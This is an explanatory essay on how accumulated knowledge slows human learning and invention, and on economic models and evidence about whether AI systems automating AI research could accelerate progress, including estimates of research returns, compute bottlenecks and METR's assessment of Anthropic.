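Mesoudi also built a simulation of individual people, who learn a series of traits in a fixed order, as students learn algebra before calculus. Each trait has 100 possible versions, roughly half of them useless. Everyone has 1,000 units of effort in a lifetime. Copying a trait takes five units, and each attempt to invent one takes ten. With nobody to copy, a typical member of the first generation makes 100 attempts and finds about 50 traits. Someone who inherits those 50 uses 250 units to copy them and has enough effort left for 75 attempts, which produce about 37 new traits. Once there are 200 traits, copying them takes all 1,000 units and leaves none for invention.

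A larger population doesn't lengthen anyone's life, so it helps only by producing better versions of each trait. When learners could choose the best version of every trait, growth beyond about 100 people added almost nothing. When they copied everything from the single most knowledgeable person, growth stopped helping at about 1,000. In that case, making invention easier could even lower the ceiling, because one person could invent several traits at once and later generations copied the poor ones along with the good ones. These learners couldn't replace the poor traits later, although real people sometimes can.

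The same problem appears in the laboratory. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) describes a computer game in which players made axes, felled trees with them and turned the logs into totem poles. Players who inherited more discoveries spent more of their time remaking inherited items and had less left for new ones.

Learning costs don't always reduce what people know. Vegvari and Foley (2014), in *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, simulated groups of foragers who could learn up to ten ways of getting food. Learning costs usually lowered the number of skills per person in large groups that had contact with their neighbours. But when better skills brought in the most extra food, learning costs left these groups with more skills, perhaps because the costs increased the pressure to learn.

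### When knowledge makes learning cheaper

Some inventions make other things easier to learn or invent. Writing and printing help people learn, while a new laboratory technique can lead to many further discoveries. Mesoudi included this effect in the simulation by making both copying and invention easier as culture accumulated. At the start, copying a trait took 100 units of a 1,000-unit lifetime, and an attempt at invention took 200. Culture grew slowly at first, then very fast, and then levelled off because each trait still took at least one unit. Rapid growth began earlier when invention became easier than when copying became easier by the same amount.

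The result is an S-shaped curve, like the one the historian of science Derek de Solla Price predicted for science in 1963. Price found that the number of papers in many fields doubled every 10 to 15 years, and argued that this couldn't continue forever. But Mesoudi is less confident in assuming that copying automatically gets easier. Fifteenth-century mathematics, for instance, did not produce the printing press.

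*Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* (André and Baumard, 2020) uses a short story by Dino Buzzati to explain why innovation slows as knowledge accumulates. Workers build the Eiffel Tower higher and higher, until climbing up and down takes their whole working day. If they had also built a lift, they could have continued. In the paper's models, knowledge can help innovation continue by freeing up time, even if it has nothing to do with learning. A better way of farming, for example, leaves people more time to study.

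### Older discoverers and larger teams

Mathematics education shows how people must study for longer as knowledge accumulates. According to Mesoudi, British children learn arithmetic, which the Babylonians had by about 2000 BC, between the ages of five and seven. They learn algebra between 11 and 14, and calculus, which dates from the late seventeenth century, between 16 and 18. Students learn measure theory, which dates from the start of the twentieth century, in a master's course at 22 or later. Mesoudi found nothing in these courses that mathematicians had discovered after about 1900.

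The economist Benjamin Jones calls this growing amount of required learning the burden of knowledge. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) presents data on the ages at which Nobel Prize winners and 286 notable inventors did their most important work. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Jones then used the American cases to estimate how people's chances of making a great discovery changed with age. These people typically became active in research at 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000. Mesoudi reads Jones's curves as peaking at about 32 in 1900 and 38 in 2000, while Jones describes the peak as moving from about 30 to nearly 40. People did not become more productive later in life to make up for the late start.

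After adjusting for field and country of birth, Jones found a rise of about eight years. He attributes about 40% of it to the ageing of the whole population, which has nothing to do with learning.

Several details suggest that longer training explains much of the rest. Nobel Prize winners were finishing their highest degrees about four years later by the end of the century. Winners who were between degrees during a world war got their doctorates about two years late, so they seem to have made up the training they missed. Physics is an exception, because the age at which physicists made great discoveries fell early in the century, reached its lowest point in the late 1920s, and then rose again. The low point came as physicists worked out quantum mechanics, which made some older theory less necessary and let young people reach the frontier quickly.

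People can also shorten their training by learning a narrower part of a field. Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, tested this idea on ordinary inventors. Suppose that

training time = breadth of expertise × distance to the frontier

Jones found that American inventors trained longer and specialized more narrowly between 1975 and 2000. Their age at first patent rose by 0.6 years a decade, and they became less likely to switch fields between patents. The teams behind patents also grew by more than 10% a decade, as specialists had to combine what they knew. If people train 20% longer but their expertise is 20% narrower, the distance to the frontier of knowledge must have grown by 50% (1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5).

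Hollywood film crews have also become larger and more specialized. Derex cites a study in which the average crew grew from about eight people in the 1910s to about 604 in the 2000s, and the number of different jobs from about seven to 283. Teams can therefore hold far more knowledge than any one member, but they have to spend time coordinating.

The essay *Against the burden of knowledge* accepts most of these trends but disputes the explanation. Discoveries often make old knowledge unnecessary. Astronomers once spent years learning Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles for predicting the movements of the planets, and after Copernicus they no longer had to. Tools also reduce what people need to learn, so someone can write useful software without knowing how to make a computer chip. The essay suggests that researchers are getting older because universities and funders favour established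 people and safe projects.

One reader objected that whoever replaces a theory still has to master it to show that the new one is better, and that students still learn Newton's mechanics despite Einstein. The essay's explanation also fits the patent data less well, since inventors don't depend on academic funders in the same way. But Jones can't measure the distance to the frontier directly, and a more competitive career could also make people train longer and specialise. *Age and Scientific Genius*, a review by Jones, Reedy and Weinberg, confirms the rise in average age but stresses that some scientists still make pioneering contributions very early or very late. The rise is well established, but it is less certain how much of it comes from the burden of knowledge.

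### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Even people who have learned everything they need to make a technology may improve it slowly if they don't know why it works. They have to make a change, see what happens and keep the change if it helps. The sound holes of the violin and its ancestors seem to have developed this way. Derex describes how they changed over centuries from circles to f-shapes, which doubled how efficiently the air inside the instrument produced sound. Over the next two centuries the holes became about 30% longer, which added another 60% or so. Copying mistakes and a preference for louder instruments could account for this pace, though some makers may have experimented deliberately.

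In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people could improve a device without coming to understand it. They built a wheel with four spokes, each with a weight that people could set in any of 12 positions, for 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel rolled down a one-metre track. It went faster with the weights near the centre, which made it easier to spin, and an uneven arrangement could also help by giving it a better start.

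The participants were 140 French students in chains of five. Each saw the previous student's last two arrangements and the resulting speeds, then had five attempts to make the wheel faster. In half the chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Afterwards, everyone predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

In the chains without theories, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 124 metres an hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, which closed about 70% of the gap to the maximum of 154. The average number of correct predictions barely changed over the same generations, from 4.6 to 4.5.

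Inheriting a written theory made no clear difference to the speed of the wheels. Of the 56 people who inherited one, only six got a theory that covered both factors, while 32 got one that covered a single factor and 18 got something irrelevant. People with a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test had understated how much people learned. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that people could answer "no difference" for each pair, which was never correct, so someone guessing at random would get about 3.3 answers right instead of five. When the Lyon team repeated the experiment with new tests that left out this option, people's understanding improved along with the wheels.

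*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, with 90 participants, which again produced faster wheels. Scores on the original type of test were unrelated to wheel speed, but Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing pictures of them. Participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels.

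The students weren't searching blindly either. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin points out that they avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. With only 25 attempts per chain, random choices would have had about a 0.1% chance of including the best arrangement. Still, a good arrangement is easier to find than the best one, and gradual improvement can reach a good one without much insight.

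Together, the three experiments support a weaker claim than the original one, that people can improve a device without fully understanding it and may learn something about it on the way. Similarly, skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who depend on their bows, understand some of the mechanical trade-offs in their designs but not others. In a review of such experiments, Derex and colleagues conclude that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for improvement.

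### When trial and error runs out

Derex has since pointed out a limit of the wheel experiment. The wheel has a best arrangement, and once people find it they can't improve it further. Derex distinguishes this fine-tuning from using a new natural effect. For example, chimpanzees that sharpen a wooden spear with their teeth could get better at biting, but biting crushes the fibres, so the spear will never be very sharp. To make a sharper one, they would need a different effect, such as cutting the wood with a stone flake.

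Bicycles improved in both ways. When pedals turned the front wheel directly, makers fitted larger and larger front wheels so that each turn of the pedals took the rider further. This made the bicycles dangerously unstable. The chain drive solved the problem by letting a smaller wheel take the rider just as far with each turn of the pedals. Makers could not have arrived at it by adjusting the wheel.

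Blind trial and error can find some new effects, as when an animal cracks a nut by accident. But many effects bring no reward until someone combines them with others. A springy branch is no use for hunting until a person has imagined a bow and spent time on versions that don't work. Derex therefore thinks this kind of invention probably requires causal reasoning and a willingness to work towards distant goals.

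Understanding also matters when circumstances change. For generations, people have safely prepared manioc, a root that can be poisonous, without knowing what each step does. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that someone who has only memorised a method may not know how to adapt it when the usual materials run out.

### What AI systems have to learn again

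Learning existing knowledge is much less of a burden for AI than for people. Each human researcher must be educated separately, but a model learns from a large part of the written record in a few months of training, and developers can then copy it a million times without training it again. A researcher who becomes active at 31 and works until 70 has spent 44% of those 70 years preparing. A developer who divides computing power equally between training a model and running it uses 50% of the total for learning, which is no better. But if the copies do ten times as much work without further training, the share falls to 9%.

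AI has an advantage over people in how long learning takes and in copying what has been learned, but not in how much it learns from each example. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which is roughly 100,000 times as much language as a child hears by the age of 13. Needing so much text hardly matters for established subjects, because there is plenty to read, but it could matter at the frontier of research, where a new idea may appear in only a handful of papers.

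Training costs could also impose a burden of knowledge on AI developers. Suppose each new model is twice as large as the last and trains on twice as much text, so training costs about four times as much, while the developer's computing budget only doubles. If training takes 20% of the budget now, it will take 40% in the next generation and 80% in the one after that, leaving less and less for research. This is the same limit as Mesoudi's ceiling, except that training is repeated for each new model rather than for each person. More efficient training would raise the ceiling, as writing did for people, and developers don't have to retrain a whole model for every new discovery.

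Anything discovered after training has to fit into the text a model can handle at once, unless developers change its weights. A model with room for a million tokens could hold about 66 research papers of 15,000 tokens each. If its own work needs 400,000 tokens, it has room for only 40 papers. Summaries save space but lose detail, and searching works only if the model can specify what to look for.

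People managed the growth of knowledge by dividing it among specialists. AI has less need to do this because one model can draw on some knowledge of every field. In principle, it could connect two ideas that no human specialist has seen together. But 10,000 narrow topics form almost 50 million pairs, most of which lead nowhere, and having read about both topics isn't enough for a model to identify which pairs are worth trying. If developers divide the work among specialised agents instead, coordinating them takes effort, as it does in human teams.

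### Whether AI can skip the trials

AI researchers have often improved their methods without understanding them. In 2020 the Google researcher Noam Shazeer reported that several variants of one component made language models work better, but he offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". If progress depends on this kind of trial and error, even a smarter researcher has to wait for experimental results.

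Good predictions can remove much of the waiting. Someone who knows the physics of the wheel can have a computer calculate the speed of all 20,736 arrangements without rolling any of them. AI developers can do something similar for parts of their work. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final training error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI already knew the method and was predicting how a larger version would perform. Some of the model's specific abilities were harder to predict, and developers have even less evidence about a method that nobody has tried.

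The value of prediction also depends on how many trials fail. In the experiment by Srikanth and colleagues, an AI system tried 99 rewrites of a research agent and kept seven. If it had predicted half of the 92 failures without rejecting any successes, it would have needed 53 trials, which would have taken a little over four days instead of eight. With perfect predictions, it would have needed seven trials, about a fourteenth as many. The saving could be larger if the system used its predictions to screen thousands of ideas it would never have had time to try.

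But if a good idea is wrongly predicted to fail, the mistake may go unnoticed because nobody tests the idea. Similarly, the students who inherited a theory about one factor stopped exploring the other. Copies of one model might all overlook the same ideas. Developers could check for this by occasionally running experiments that the model predicts will fail.

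## When research feeds back on itself fast enough to accelerate

Even if AI research requires many experiments, better AI systems can do more of the work. Each improvement then allows more research, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty. Human history has a similar long-running loop, in which more people had more ideas and better technology fed more people.

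### A million years of population growth

The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In the model, a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many people there are, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the population. The model also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that the population soon grows to whatever size its technology can feed. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

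Estimates of the world population fit this roughly until the 1960s.

| Date | Population | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

On average, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. A population that followed this rule exactly would become infinite on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar equation and announced, presumably as a joke, that the date would be Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

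Nobody was counting people for most of this period, so Kremer's population figures before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Nearly all his figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer found similar results in three other sets of estimates, but agreement between long-run series can be misleading because they share sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a supplement to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, traces some of the overlap. Angus Maddison's pre-1500 estimates draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones, and Bradford De Long's estimates of world output use Kremer's population figures.

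The broad trend would hold even if the estimates were far off, though. Kremer puts average population growth at less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600. So the acceleration started long before the Industrial Revolution. But the Black Death and the Mongol conquests interrupted it, and in some of Kremer's tests the link between population and growth disappears for centuries.

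This trend alone can't show that larger populations caused faster progress. Kremer's better evidence comes from regions that lost contact with one another when the seas rose after the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The five regions rank in the same order by land area, and so presumably by original population. If size made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

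However, five regions is a very small sample, and they differed in more than size. Some had many more plants and animals suited to farming, for example. The model also predicted far too few people in the Americas. When Kremer set the strength of the loop to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre there, against an estimated 0.36. That strength was also about six times what the world population figures imply. The regional evidence therefore supports the idea that population mattered, but does not reliably show how much.

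### Why the human loop stopped accelerating

Population can grow only as fast as people have and raise children. As technology improved faster, it eventually outpaced population growth, and incomes rose. At low incomes, more food had meant more surviving children, but at high incomes people chose to have fewer children. Kremer therefore expected rising incomes to slow population growth, without famine or environmental collapse.

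Kremer's figures imply that the world population took about 300 years to grow from 400 million to 800 million, 125 years to double again, and 65 years to reach 3.2 billion. The next doubling, to 6.4 billion, took about 40 years. United Nations projections from 2024 indicate that the population will never reach 12.8 billion.

Technology kept improving because a growing share of people went into research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, measured research productivity as the rate of technological improvement divided by the effective number of researchers. In the United States, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, so technology was improving only a little more than half as fast as before. Keeping up the regular doubling in the density of computer chips took more than 18 times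 as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The burden of knowledge may be part of the reason research productivity fell.

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had earlier proposed a model in which ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Technology can then improve at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. If the number stays the same, the percentage improvement shrinks each year. Kremer showed that a version of this model can fit both the long acceleration and the steadier growth of recent decades. Growth could speed up only while better technology led to a larger population.

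### The condition for acceleration in AI

AI could restore the link, because better software lets the same chips do more research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson call runaway acceleration under these conditions a software intelligence explosion.

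In the simplest example, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, so progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress still accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

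The returns to research, *r*, express this as a single number. It is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The time each doubling takes follows from it:

1. To double software once, cumulative effort has to double 1/*r* times, which multiplies it by 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling of software therefore requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the AI systems supply twice as much effort per month.
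4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 30, 21, 15, 11, 8 | 99 days |
| 1 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 300 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 4.4 years |

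If *r* stayed at 2, the formula would allow any number of doublings within about 102 days. Eth and Davidson don't expect that to happen literally, because fixed hardware has physical limits and *r* would have to fall as software approached them. If *r* were 0.7, progress would slow over time, but software would still become about 32 times better in the first ten months. They think this could be comparable to the current annual improvement in leading AI systems, including the contribution of new hardware.

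In Bloom's data, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while annual research effort doubled about four times, which implies an *r* of roughly 5. Research on chips became much less productive per researcher, yet its *r* was far above 1. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom's estimates imply an *r* of about a third. So we can't tell from falling research productivity whether AI progress would accelerate.

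### How well anyone knows r

To estimate *r* before AI can do all the research, analysts compare past software improvements with the growth in human research effort. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Eth and Davidson report that its central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. In fields less relevant to today's leading AI systems, the central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for learning to play games from less data, and 3.5 for a class of logic problems.

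Eth and Davidson then adjust for two things these figures leave out. Developers also improve models after their main training, for example by giving them better tools, and new software can make a model more capable as well as cheaper. Each might double *r*, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the past improvements happened while computing power was growing rapidly, so they reduce the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply of chips. At 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 29% less time, so the range includes both a rapid slowdown and an explosion. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it.

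Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated how fast software might improve after AI takes over the research. They assumed a 60% chance that progress then accelerates, an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, and room for software to improve between a million and ten quadrillion times before it reaches its limits. They found about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress fits into one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years does. Both studies draw heavily on the same work by Epoch AI, so this one doesn't provide an independent estimate of *r*.

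Ho and Whitfill, who have worked on such estimates, think the evidence is weak. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they point out that counting papers in one field misses ideas from elsewhere. Language models, for instance, use a type of connection between layers that owes a lot to research on image recognition. Including more of the academic research that contributes to progress might raise the estimate of *r*, because academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at AI companies.

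The underlying model may also fail when research effort grows by factors of thousands, because economists designed it for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments. The model also usually treats better AI as more researchers of the same ability. But a system twice as intelligent might be far more useful than two copies of the original, or it might be much harder to build than one twice as efficient.

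Ho and Whitfill would rather see experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing the improvements they find. One reader of their essay doubted that this would help much and preferred to study the obstacles, such as difficulty learning on the job, that keep AI from doing particular research tasks.

### Researchers without enough chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The condition for acceleration so far leaves this out, because it assumes that more researchers always bring proportionally more research. Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. They used logarithmic growth rates of about 1.1 a year for software efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, effort grew at about 1.15 a year, and *r* was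 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96.

That is just below 1, but it describes a company whose computing power was growing quickly. If only the number of AI researchers doubles, and researchers account for a third of the effort, total effort rises by 26%. The next doubling of software needs about 2.06 times as much effort as the last, so it takes about 1.6 times as long. Ho and Whitfill describe this as cutting *r* to a third of its value, which brings all their estimates below 1.

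How severe the shortage is depends on how easily researchers can make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. Economists call the quantity the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Above 1, researchers and computing power are substitutes, so enough of one can largely replace the other. Below 1, they are complements, like cooks and ovens, and extra researchers eventually stop helping. If the two are equally important to begin with, a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips would have these effects:

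| *σ* | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | About 330 times |

If *σ* is below 1, a software intelligence explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion on their own.

One estimate of *σ* comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A 1% increase in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with about 2.58% more computing per employee, which gives a *σ* of about 2.58. At that value, computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

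But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing ones. Whitfill and Wu's other estimate therefore measures computing power by the number of experiments of that size it can run, and the result was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

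The estimates conflict because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose the price of a calculation halves, wages double, and a leading model takes ten times as many calculations to train. Relative to wages, a calculation then costs a quarter of what it did, but an experiment at the scale of a leading model costs two and a half times as much. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on computing, they are either switching to something that has become cheaper, as people do with substitutes, or paying more for something they can't do without.

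The data can't settle which interpretation is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company had the computing power to run, and they warn that their lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

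Eth and Davidson give several reasons why a shortage of chips might matter less. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can often predict how large models will behave from small ones. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little computing power.

However, more efficient software doesn't let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware if the experiments have to grow along with the best models. If software becomes ten times as efficient and developers use the gain to build models that would once have needed ten times as much compute, a full-sized experiment takes as much compute as before. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that new hardware may have helped researchers by letting them work at larger scales, where nobody had yet found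 the easy improvements. With fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale.

Companies keep adding chips, so assuming a fixed supply is an unusually strict test of whether the feedback loop can accelerate. It is harder to say whether the supply could keep up with a rapidly growing number of AI researchers.

### How long each round takes

Most of these models treat progress as continuous, so each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines what changes when improvements arrive in rounds. A round might last the months needed to train a new model or the seconds needed to rewrite the software around it. Ord calls this length the generation time.

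Suppose each round lasts a month and adds the square of the system's current ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in four months. If the same growth were continuous, ability would become infinite after one month. Growth in fixed rounds can therefore be extremely fast and keep getting faster without ever reaching infinity. To reach infinity in a finite time, the rounds have to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

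In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of how AI progress could accelerate. If AI systems design faster chips and then run on them, the first doubling of speed might take two years, the next one year and the next six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Eth and Davidson make a similar calculation for training. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. Developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, though, which leaves less for building better models.

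Ord thinks the rounds will probably stop getting shorter well before their length reaches zero. Some, such as rewriting the software around a model, are already very short, but they change only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Ord suggests that progress might first accelerate as AI systems shorten each round to machine speed, then continue at a steady, much higher rate of growth, and finally level off as improvements run out.

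This makes infinite growth less plausible, but it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. A minimum length for each round of research also matters less if each round achieves a lot.

Ord's analysis also implies that measurements of *r* over a few months of an explosion describe only those months, because growth can weaken or strengthen later. An *r* above 1 this year is therefore evidence of acceleration, but not of how long it will last. Ord recommends tracking the generation time as well, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report it.

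### Friction and diminishing returns

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will play a central part in its own development without causing a fast takeoff. Lambert thinks a runaway loop requires that AI systems be able to keep improving themselves, that each generation bring bigger improvements than the last, and that the loop not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, with more repetition and waste as companies add agents and computing power.

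One source of friction is that AI agents are best at improving a single score, and a model can score higher without becoming more useful. According to Lambert, the best human researchers make many ideas work together, and most of the difficulty in refining a trained model is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making it worse at other things. In the experiment by Srikanth and colleagues described earlier, an agent selected on one score also did well on four outside benchmarks. This suggests that narrow selection can bring broader improvements, but those benchmarks also had clear scores.

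Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The supporting evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. But this shows only that inventions became rarer relative to the population, and chips improved exponentially for decades even as chip researchers became much less productive. Friction lowers *r*, but we would have to measure *r* to know whether it falls below 1, and Lambert doesn't give a number.

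Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but how it looks depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially with the rating, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds.

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong as current data suggest it is just to sustain itself. Naam argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

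These trends alone don't show that the loop is weak. In the usual model, exponential progress takes exponentially growing effort even when *r* is well above 1. *r* exceeds 1 when software doubles more often than effort does. If software doubles four times while effort doubles twice, *r* is 2. Naam's estimate also relies on data from a period when people still did much of the research, and the loop could be stronger or weaker without them.

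Naam acknowledges that the estimate could be wrong, that better data are needed, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay, finds it well argued but remains undecided because the argument depends on many assumptions. Smith also doubts that whether a runaway loop occurs matters much in practice, since AI may soon far exceed people in most respects even without one.

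### People and chips as the missing input

The human record shows that a feedback loop between research and its inputs can accelerate for thousands of years, and that the acceleration can end when one input stops growing fast enough. We can't infer the value of *r* for AI from it, because even within human research *r* seems to have varied widely, from about 5 for chips to a third for the American economy.

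Better technology also increased the number of human researchers more than it would increase the number of AI researchers. In Kremer's model, a growing population on a fixed amount of land produces less food per person. If land accounts for a third of production, doubling the level of technology lets the same land feed eight times as many people. Progress could then accelerate as long as each doubling of technology took less than eight times as much research effort as the last, which is true for any *r* above one-third. Doubling the efficiency of AI software only doubles the number of copies that the same chips can run, so *r* has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

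AI is much less likely to run short of researchers, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. AI also has no equivalent of parents choosing to have fewer children as they get richer. But better software doesn't by itself produce more chips. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, a shortage of chips could limit AI research as falling birth rates limited the human loop. Progress would then eventually depend on how fast companies could build more chips.

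## How far AI has sped up AI research so far

AI systems already do part of the research that produces better ones, so outsiders no longer have to infer the strength of this feedback loop from economic history alone. By late 2026, models at one leading company were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because of AI assistance. There is much less evidence that AI was coming up with the important new ideas.

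### A year of progress that used to take two

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks.

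The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
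| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Progress sped up to 1.9 times its old rate. This result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the trend otherwise unchanged, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

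METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it was removing information that could help other AI developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though researchers had seen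 early signs that this might change.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by rewarding successful solutions to problems. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models show a similar change about a year later, perhaps because Anthropic was later to benefit from this kind of training. If AI assistance had brought a second doubling, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as they did before 2024, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

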